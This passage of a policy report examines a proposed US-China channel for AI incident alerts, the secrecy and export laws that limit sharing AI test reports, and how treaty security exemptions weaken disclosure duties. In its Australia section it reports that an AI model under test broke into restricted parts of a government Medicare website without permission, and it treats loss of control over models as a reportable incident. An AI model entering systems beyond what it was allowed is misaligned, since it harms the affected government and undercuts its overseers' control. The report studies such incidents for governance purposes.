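Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but they did not formalise it. On 20 September, Bessent held talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics.

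After the Washington summit, each government published its own version of what the presidents had agreed. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's official news agency, Xinhua, called it a channel for "AI-related incidents" in its bulletin *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

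The difference in vocabulary may just be branding, but it could cause trouble later, because a Chinese official might count a malfunctioning drone as an AI incident while an American official might not think of it as superintelligence.

The announcements also differed on which incidents would call for a warning. Bessent's proposal on 20 September was about incidents that could affect national security. The joint wording a few days later referred to incidents without that condition. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious" incidents. A break-in that exposed only harmless statistics would be an incident, but probably not a serious one, and might not affect national security.

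Warnings about military incidents may go through a different channel. China's foreign ministry said after the summit that the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has said which of the two arrangements would carry a warning about an AI system in a weapon.

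The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that China's public summary did not list that topic and that the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

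Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi called for coordination, and Trump responded by naming super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

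Xinhua did not mention the incident channel in its account of the meeting, nor did Bessent in the remarks of 20 November that AsiaOne carried. The one concrete result Bessent announced was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work.

It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. The presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Neither government has published a threshold for alerts, named the office that would send and receive them, or described what should happen after one arrives. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

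### What a duty would have changed for Australia

The break-in at the Australian Medicare site shows how an alert can fail between friendly countries. OpenAI's model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, at least two months later. Information Age reported that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

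Australia and the United States are close allies whose intelligence and cybersecurity agencies talk all the time, so a better communication channel between the two governments would not have helped. The delay must have arisen earlier. Either the company had not yet noticed the break-in, it had noticed but not reported it, or it had told American officials who did not pass the report on.

If the United States had owed Australia a duty copied from the 1986 convention, the US government would have been responsible for reporting an accident at a private American company, but only if it knew about the accident could it have done so. If OpenAI had told nobody, the duty alone would have changed nothing in June. It might still have had a large effect over time, because a government responsible for reporting its companies' accidents has a strong reason to make the companies disclose them.

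The threshold for reporting would also have been a problem. The threshold in the 1986 convention is based on how much harm another country might suffer. Under that test, an American official could have decided in good faith that the incident did not qualify, because OpenAI said no individual's records were exposed. A threshold based on the type of event would have covered it. For example, states could promise to report any case in which a model gets into another government's computers without permission, whatever it finds there. This test is easier to apply on the first day, before anyone knows the extent of the damage.

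The warning itself would have been easy to write. The convention's first message contains only what happened, when and where. An American official could have told Canberra that a model under test at OpenAI had entered restricted parts of a named website on a certain date, that the company believed the intrusion had stopped, and whom to call. None of this would have revealed how the model works. Australian engineers could then have closed the gap, looked for signs that anyone else had used it, and asked OpenAI to keep its records.

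Earlier notice might not have prevented much harm in this case, since little occurred. But the Australians could not have known that in June, and for more than two months they ran a government website with a weakness that a foreign company's model had already found.

If the site had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the same short message would still have been safe to send. A duty to send the first message, with follow-up questions left to negotiation, would avoid most of the conflict with secrecy laws.

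### Would the channel be worth having?

Supporters say a warning system needs very little trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal only requires the two governments to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Sun thought named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considered the mechanism a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily adopt. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

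Sceptics doubt that anyone would use the channel properly. Harjani also raised this question, and expected companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share no criteria for which incidents call for notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

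The political setting is discouraging. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent's proposal, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their outputs. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Some American supporters of talks have also described them in ways that would alarm Chinese officials. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

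A government could also abuse the channel by passing off spying as an accident. If Chinese engineers caught an American intelligence agency's model in a ministry's network, the US government could claim that a company's test had gone wrong. An alert sent before the victim has noticed anything is more believable, because a government that was spying undetected would normally keep quiet.

Some invented numbers show how much this depends on reliable reporting. Suppose American models commit 200 break-ins, of which 100 are accidents and 100 are espionage. Washington promptly reports 80 of the accidents, and also reports 5 of the espionage cases as accidents. Espionage then accounts for 5 of the 85 break-ins that Beijing is told about (6 per cent) and 95 of the 115 that it has to discover for itself (83 per cent). If Washington reports only 20 of the accidents, along with the same 5 espionage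 cases, espionage makes up 20 per cent of the reported break-ins and 54 per cent of the rest.

Good reporting makes alerts more reassuring, as supporters hope, but sceptics have a fair point because it also makes silence more alarming. In the first case, 20 accidents go unreported, perhaps because the companies never noticed them, and Beijing would have good reason to mistake each one for an attack. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that either side may ask about an incident it discovers and will get an answer within a fixed time. Article 5 of the 1971 agreement allows such requests but sets no deadline.

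The sceptics argue most convincingly that the channel would not calm the competition, but few of its supporters claim it would. Their case against the channel itself is weaker, because it would cost little to run and would not require either government to reveal how a model works. The governments could start working on the poor record of unanswered calls before any incident occurs. Operators in Washington and Moscow have long kept their hotline working by exchanging test messages around the clock, including passages from literature. Similar tests between Washington and Beijing would show officials whether the other side was answering.

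## The secrecy laws that AI information would have to pass

A government can promise in a treaty to share information about AI and still lack the legal power to collect that information from companies or send it abroad.

### What governments can demand from AI companies

The European Union has the broadest powers. Under its AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model's training will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must also test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties mainly concern models for the European market, and the Act excludes military and national security uses.

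European officials must protect the trade secrets and source code they receive. But Article 78 of the EU AI Act already allows them to share confidential information with regulators in other countries, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while officials check their claims, and notes that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

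SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a model that broke into a foreign government's website and hurt nobody would probably not qualify. Ziosi wrote that California still has to ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office may pass them to the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments, and the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign governments without Congress's consent.

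More demanding state bills have failed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The bills that became law were modest and mirror what companies already do, so state officials mostly receive information that the companies were already producing for themselves.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how much there was and how the algorithms work, and they must keep the answers confidential. The rules do not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, but Chinese authorities can learn about such a model through other laws. The National Intelligence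 Law requires companies to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law requires them to give the police and state security agencies data needed for national security.

The US government has no comparable general law. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government piece by two members of Congress. Much of the testing has taken place at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which IAPP's *A view from DC* called the government's voluntary testing ground.

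The pressure on companies has since grown. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, and reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can set conditions on how officials use its information, and an obvious one would be a ban on passing it to China.

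### What three bills in Congress would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, the first of the three bills, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since revised it.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Loss of control, which the bill does not define, would count even if nobody was hurt. Under this rule, an American official could have learned of the Medicare break-in within three days of OpenAI discovering it, if OpenAI had judged that it had lost control of the model.

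Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also send the department a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal models. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, whose staff would see unredacted records and send the department an assessment at least every six months. A company that supplied a model in secret for national security reasons could delay its public report, but the department would still get a copy.

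The bill would also restrict what officials could do with this information. The department would have to limit access to incident and risk reports to personnel "with a specific need to know". State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, but the reporting provisions do not mention foreign governments. Companies could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and the verifiers' assessments would be exempt from public records requests. These protections are sensible for a domestic regulator, but under them an official who wanted to send a report to the Chinese government, or even the Australian one, would have to find the authority in some other law.

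Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues reported that both MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations for testing.

Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The bill would also require incident reports and allow civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

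SAFE would give the US government the most information to disclose, because its own staff would have run the tests. But using government staff would also make the results easier to classify, because the government would own its evaluators' notes.

### American secrecy laws

The main American secrecy rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009. An official can classify information only if its release could be expected to damage national security, it falls into a listed category such as military plans or intelligence methods, and the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. An AI company's own test results are therefore usually not classified, even if they are alarming, but the results of a test it runs for the Pentagon can be.

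Under the US Atomic Energy Act, any data about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

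No law makes AI research secret from birth in this way. The Atomic Energy Act can still apply to a test report, because some tests check whether a model can help somebody build a nuclear bomb, and a correct answer could itself be Restricted Data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for this ability since 2024.

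The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US defence agencies have a patent application kept secret, even one from a private inventor. According to the notes to *Article VIII* of a draft AI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the US government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. The Act is a smaller obstacle for frontier AI, because a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never applies for a patent on it.

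Export controls reach much further into private research. The Commerce Department controls technology with both military and civilian uses, and the State Department controls technical data about weapons. An email or a conversation can be an export. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to China. The same rule would apply if a foreign inspector learned controlled technology by looking at equipment in a Texas data centre. *Article VIII* would require governments to open some research on training methods and chips to review by an international agency. Under current American law, some of the agency's staff might need licences to read that research.

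But export controls on dual-use technology do not generally apply to published information. An American company can post a method online, where Chinese army engineers can read it, although it might need a licence to send the same pages privately to one Chinese official. The rules on software for breaking into computers also exempt information that people exchange to repair a flaw or respond to an intrusion, as long as it goes to those responsible for the repair. So the short alert in the imagined break-in at a Chinese ministry should need no export licence.

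In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that these rules would cover the weights of the most capable unpublished models. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it was withdrawing those controls. Each change required only a new regulation.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to reveal a firm's confidential business information unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation can provide that authority only if it rests on a power that Congress granted. For the same reason, a promise by the President to share companies' test results would probably not be enough. The Act does not prevent disclosure if the company agrees to it.

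If a company refuses consent, Congress can still authorise the disclosure, but the government may have to pay. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court decided that a company's trade secrets are property. The government had promised to keep some of Monsanto's pesticide data confidential, and breaking that promise could amount to taking the property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. A government that expects to share AI reports with other states would be wise to tell companies so before it collects them.

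| US law | Who can allow release to another state | Maximum penalty | Exception for treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 and the espionage laws | The President or the head of the agency | 10 years for an official who gives classified information to a foreign agent; life or death for the worst espionage | None, but the President can authorise disclosure |
| Atomic Energy Act | The Energy Department, by declassifying; the President, under a cooperation agreement | Life | For data needed to verify a treaty or account for nuclear weapons |
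| Invention Secrecy Act | The Patent Office, if the agency behind the order agrees | 2 years | Arrangements with some allies |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | 20 years and $1 million | For international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates |
| Arms Export Control Act | State Department, and for China also the President | 20 years and $1 million | Defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia |
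| Trade Secrets Act | The company, or Congress | 1 year and dismissal | Only if the treaty or a statute has the force of domestic law |

### Chinese secrecy laws

China's State Secrets Law covers national defence, diplomacy, economic development, and "science and technology". The revised version, in force since May 2024, adds a duty to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do harm if they leaked. An AI laboratory with state funding could easily hold both kinds of secret. Officials decide what is secret, and an outsider has no reliable way to check beforehand whether a test result qualifies.

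The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. That ban would not stop a Chinese company from answering a foreign research institute. But CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the controls on chip exports to China, so a cautious Chinese lawyer might well treat a question from CAISI as one from law enforcement. The same law also limits the export of "important data", which generally requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration.

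A separate Chinese rule from 2021 prohibits giving details of an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A Chinese company whose model found such a flaw in American software could tell the American maker but not the American government.

The Counter-Espionage Law is the vaguest of these laws. Since July 2023 its definition of espionage has included illegally providing "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. The law has no licensing procedure, so an engineer cannot get permission in advance. An official instruction to share a report would presumably make sharing it legal, but the engineer would still have to guess how much they could safely add when answering follow-up questions.

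China's export controls resemble the American ones. The Export Control Law covers technology and related data, and applies when a Chinese citizen or company supplies them to a foreigner. The government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export or may not export at all. In 2020 the government added methods for personalised recommendations, the kind of algorithm TikTok uses, while the American government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business.

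| Chinese law | Who can allow release to another state | Maximum penalty | Exception for treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Senior authorities, under separate state rules | Death, under the Criminal Law, for supplying secrets abroad with especially grave harm | None specific |
| Data Security Law, on foreign law enforcement | The competent Chinese authority | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and loss of business licence | Authorities handle requests under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity |
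| Counter-Espionage Law | No procedure | As for state secrets in criminal cases; otherwise 15 days' detention and fines | None specific |
| Export Control Law | Ministry of Commerce for most technology, military authorities for weapons | Fines of up to ten times the value of the deal, and prosecution in serious cases | Allows cooperation under treaties, but does not remove the need for a licence |

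### British secrecy laws

The British government can authorise most releases without changing the law. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for officials and government contractors to disclose certain information about defence, intelligence or international relations without lawful authority. An official who discloses something as part of an official duty has lawful authority, so the Act needs no exception for disclosures under treaties. It also protects confidential information that Britain receives from other states, which matters to any government considering sending Britain a report.

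The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying. Under the new Act, someone who passes protected information to a foreign power, for a purpose they know is harmful to Britain's safety or interests, can go to prison for life. An official carrying out a treaty on a minister's instructions is unlikely to commit this offence. The Act also made it an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power without the consent of someone entitled to give it. This offence has no general exception for treaties or friendly countries. British officials would therefore want a company's consent, or an Act of Parliament, before sending its training methods abroad.

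Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. It may also hold information from the US government. Governments usually share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on without permission, so Britain could need US approval to include a joint test in its own report to China.

### One test report, sent in both directions

Suppose an American company finds in December 2026 that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs power stations, and a treaty requires the United States to send China any evaluation that reveals a dangerous ability. The company's evaluation report has five parts: a summary with the score, the testers' method for getting the best performance from the model, details of two unrepaired flaws in German software, results from a Pentagon test network, and the model's answers to questions about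 nuclear weapons. A Chinese company in Hangzhou writes an identical report about its own model, and the treaty requires China to send that one to Washington.

| Part of the report | Permissions to send it to Beijing | Permissions to send it to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and score | The company's consent | The company's consent, and a decision that the summary contains no state or work secrets |
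| Testing method | The company's consent, and probably a Commerce Department licence | The company's consent, and a Ministry of Commerce licence if the method is on a control list |
| Flaws in German software | None from Commerce if the recipient is responsible for repairs, but possibly clearance from intelligence agencies | An exemption from the ministries behind the 2021 rule |
| Military network results | Defense Department approval, and State Department approval for weapons data | Approval from the military's own secrecy authorities |
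| Nuclear weapons answers | Declassification by the Energy Department, or a cooperation agreement that Congress can examine | Approval at the highest level, presumably |

The American company would have to give its report to the government before any of this could start, and no federal law in force clearly requires this. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the finding might appear in the company's next quarterly summary, but it would not count as an incident, because the model had not yet broken into anything outside the test. The Chinese filing rules would not clearly apply to the Hangzhou company's unreleased model either, but Chinese officials could obtain that company's report through the other laws.

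The summary in the first row is much easier to share than the rest. If the American company agreed, its government could send it within a day, or the company could publish it directly. The summary would also provide most of the benefit, because it would warn Chinese power companies to check their defences. Knowing about the two flaws would help them act on the warning, but those should be reported to the German manufacturer, which the law in both countries allows.

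The remaining parts would take many weeks, and Beijing would probably never receive the last one. Energy Department officials could declassify a sentence saying that the model had given dangerous answers, but they would have no reason to declassify the answers themselves. The testing method would be the hardest part to settle, because Chinese experts would need it to judge the score but could also use it on their own models.

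In the other direction, from China to the United States, fewer permissions are needed on paper, but they are harder to predict. An American lawyer can look up most of the relevant rules and apply for a licence, while a Chinese manager has to consider whether an official will later decide that the summary contained a secret. The manager could go to prison, and so has good reason to send nothing without an explicit order. American testers could sometimes do without the report, however, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights and anyone can test those models.

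### Permissions that need a legislature

The President could grant most of the American permissions alone. Classification rests on an executive order, and Congress has left most decisions about export licences to the executive. The President can even make exceptions, in the national interest, to the ban on weapons exports to China that Congress imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Officials could also approve a standard alert form in advance, so that nobody had to apply for a licence during a crisis.

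Congress would have to act on three other matters. Only a statute can give the government a secure general power to demand information from AI companies. Only Congress, or a treaty that operates directly as domestic law, can let officials disclose a company's trade secrets against its will. The President cannot share nuclear weapons data with China outside the limits Congress has set. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. An agreement the President makes alone, such as the understandings reached with Xi in 2026, generally cannot override a statute.

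In Britain, ministers can authorise the release of official secrets, but they need Parliament to compel companies to cooperate or to change what counts as a crime. The distinction matters less in China, where the Communist Party leadership controls both the ministries and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes many of the country's laws and ratifies important treaties. The committee meets about every two months, so if Xi wanted to send a report to Washington, Chinese law would not delay it for long.

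Permission that a president gives without Congress is also easy to withdraw. Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. A Chinese negotiator would have reason to prefer an American promise backed by a statute. Congress could use a pending bill for this, adding a clause to the FRONTIER Act's rules on incident reports. The clause would let the Commerce Department share a short, defined set of facts with an affected foreign government. Companies would know before filing that the department might share these facts, and an official with an urgent warning would not have to ask for their consent.

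## How exemptions for domestic law and national security weaken the duty

A clause added to the FRONTIER Act would permit American officials to share a few facts with an affected government. Negotiators often avoid the need for such permission by writing treaties that never require what secrecy laws forbid. Governments can then sign without asking their legislatures to change those laws. Each government also keeps some freedom to withhold information, and how much depends on the wording of the exemption and on who decides when it applies.

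### Where states put their exemptions

Some treaties exclude a whole subject. The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents requires its members, most of them European, to warn their neighbours about chemical spills and explosions, but it does not apply to "accidents at military installations". If both states know where an accident happened, they can usually tell whether such an exclusion applies.

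Other treaties defer to domestic law. Under the 1991 Espoo Convention, governments must tell their neighbours about planned projects, such as power stations, that could cause serious pollution across the border. But Article 2(8) leaves intact national laws that protect commercial secrets or national security. The notifying country's own laws therefore partly determine what its neighbour learns.

Under Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, no member has to provide "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The words "it considers" make this a self-judging exception, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether it applies. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls in 1949, the United States relied on this clause to avoid naming the goods it thought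 most strategic. Article 346(1)(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives EU members almost the same right.

Article 302 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea protects similar information but leaves out the words "it considers" and preserves the other side's right to start dispute proceedings. A tribunal could therefore decide for itself whether disclosure would have harmed the state's security. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) drew this distinction in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, by contrasting the GATT wording with a treaty that lacked those words.

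A state can also write its own exemption as it joins a treaty. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it attached 28 conditions. Jonathan Tucker noted in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that Condition 18 required the president to certify that no chemical sample collected by inspectors in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. The convention forbids formal reservations to its main articles, but the Senate's condition was an instruction to the president, so the other members had no chance to accept or reject it.

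Legislatures can also weaken the duty when they pass implementing legislation, the national statute that gives a treaty effect inside a state. The US Congress did this in 1998 when it let the president turn away chemical weapons inspectors.

### Why Article 27 often does not help

A state normally cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. Under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. China has joined the convention and the United States has not, but the ICJ treats the rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

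Suppose an AI treaty requires each government to report a break-in by one of its companies' models within 72 hours. The American government misses the deadline because the company refuses consent and the Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to disclose the details without it. The United States has broken the treaty, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it cannot use its own law as an excuse. An official could still go to prison for sending the report, but the breach gives China a legal complaint and Congress a reason to change the statute.

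If the treaty requires each government to report "in accordance with its domestic law", the Trade Secrets Act limits what the United States has promised. Withholding information that the Act protects is then not a failure to perform the treaty, so Article 27 does not apply.

The ICJ used this reasoning in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). France and Djibouti had agreed in 1986 to help each other with criminal investigations, each carrying out the other's requests under its own law. The Court held that Article 27 did not apply, because France was invoking its law to carry out the agreement as its terms required, not to excuse a breach.

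An exemption that one state writes alone is legally weaker than one written into a treaty. If an American president used the 1998 statute to refuse an inspection that the Chemical Weapons Convention required, American courts would follow the statute, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in domestic law. The refusal would still breach international law.

### How courts have reviewed self-judging clauses

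*Djibouti v. France* also tested a security exception. Bernard Borrel, a French judge working in Djibouti, died there in suspicious circumstances in 1995. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for its investigation file. The 1986 agreement allowed a state to refuse help if it "considers" that helping was likely to harm its security or other essential interests, but the state had to give reasons for any refusal. A French investigating judge declined to release the file because it contained intelligence documents, but France told Djibouti only that it could not comply.

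The ICJ held that the clause gave France very wide discretion but that France had to use it in good faith. The Court examined and accepted the investigating judge's reasons, including that France could not send just part of the file because information from the intelligence documents ran all the way through it. But it found that France had broken its duty to give Djibouti reasons, and added that merely citing the exception would not have been enough. The Court issued a declaration of that breach but did not order France to hand anything over.

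A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) went somewhat further in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia cited GATT Article XXI(b), which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in listed circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, supported that argument.

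The panel disagreed. It held that whether an emergency existed was a question of fact that it could decide for itself. A state may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are real. Its measures must also at least plausibly protect those interests. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

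In this kind of review, a tribunal can reject a far-fetched excuse. In 2020 another WTO panel found that Saudi Arabia's dispute with Qatar could not justify its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Finland's argument that secrecy exempted it from customs duties on imported military equipment, partly because the officials handling the data had to keep it confidential.

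The clause on information, Article XXI(a), is harder to review than the one in the Russian case. It does not list the circumstances in which it applies, so a panel could not test a government's claim by checking whether there was an emergency. The panel could ask whether the government was acting in good faith, but the government could answer that even an explanation would reveal too much.

Reviews are also slow and depend on states' consent. Djibouti waited almost two and a half years for its ruling. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the United States said it would keep the tariffs. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so an AI agreement between them would have no court to rule on disputes unless they created one. In practice, a government using a self-judging exception in such an agreement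 could decide for itself what the exception covered, limited only by what the other government would tolerate.

### The American chemical weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production and possession of chemical weapons. Members declare their stockpiles and the factories that handle dangerous chemicals, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague check the declarations in routine visits. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, for example by covering equipment, but it has no general right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

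The United States had itself proposed inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, in a draft that Vice-President George Bush took to Geneva in 1984. Amy Smithson recalled in *Still Rudderless*, an assessment of the convention's first two years, that the proposal shocked other governments.

In October 1998 Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act as part of a large spending bill. Section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code now allows the president to "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The wording covers both routine and challenge inspections, though Smithson described it as a power to refuse challenge inspections. The president does not have to give a reason or offer the inspectors another way to settle their doubts. Anyone else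 who wilfully refuses an authorised inspection breaks the law.

The act also wrote the Senate's condition on samples into law. Inspectors may take samples in the United States but may not send them abroad for analysis. They can test a sample on site, but their portable equipment has limits. If the result is unclear, the convention provides for at least two approved laboratories to examine the sample. Tucker pointed out that results from laboratories in different countries would be much more credible. If all the analysis were done in the suspected country, other governments would have to trust the country they were checking.

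A third exemption concerned the declaration of chemicals that have large commercial uses but can also go into weapons. Factories have to declare mixtures containing these chemicals unless the concentration is low. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments that 30 per cent was a suitable limit. Congress raised it to 80 per cent, so an American factory making a mixture that was half weapons ingredient did not have to declare it.

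Other parts of the law restrict inspectors less than they seem to. A company may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so officials need probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. The convention itself allows for constitutional limits on searches, so the warrant requirement is easier to reconcile with it than the president's power to refuse inspections.

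Congress could protect secrets without overriding the treaty, as it did when it barred inspections from extending to research data, patent data or prices "unless required by the Convention". The sample ban and the president's power have no such exception.

### Why Congress wanted the exemptions

Congress, not the chemical industry, demanded the exemptions. Tucker wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 assessment, that the Clinton administration had accepted them in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. Smithson reported that the industry's main trade association had helped design the inspections and had repeatedly called the burden on companies reasonable.

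This explanation fits the sample ban best, since the ban was already in the Senate's 1997 resolution. Smithson did not trace the refusal power to that resolution. The power became law 18 months after the United States joined, when the government badly needed a statute because it could not collect declarations from companies without one. Senate leaders may have obtained a promise of the power earlier, but the published record that Smithson and Tucker cited does not show whether they did.

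Some officials defended the refusal power as boilerplate that would protect the country from frivolous requests. Others called it harmless because no president would use it. Smithson answered that the convention already had a procedure for stopping frivolous requests. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, objected that if the government did not intend to use the power, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, warned that the sample ban created a huge loophole for countries that might violate the convention.

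### Did other countries copy them?

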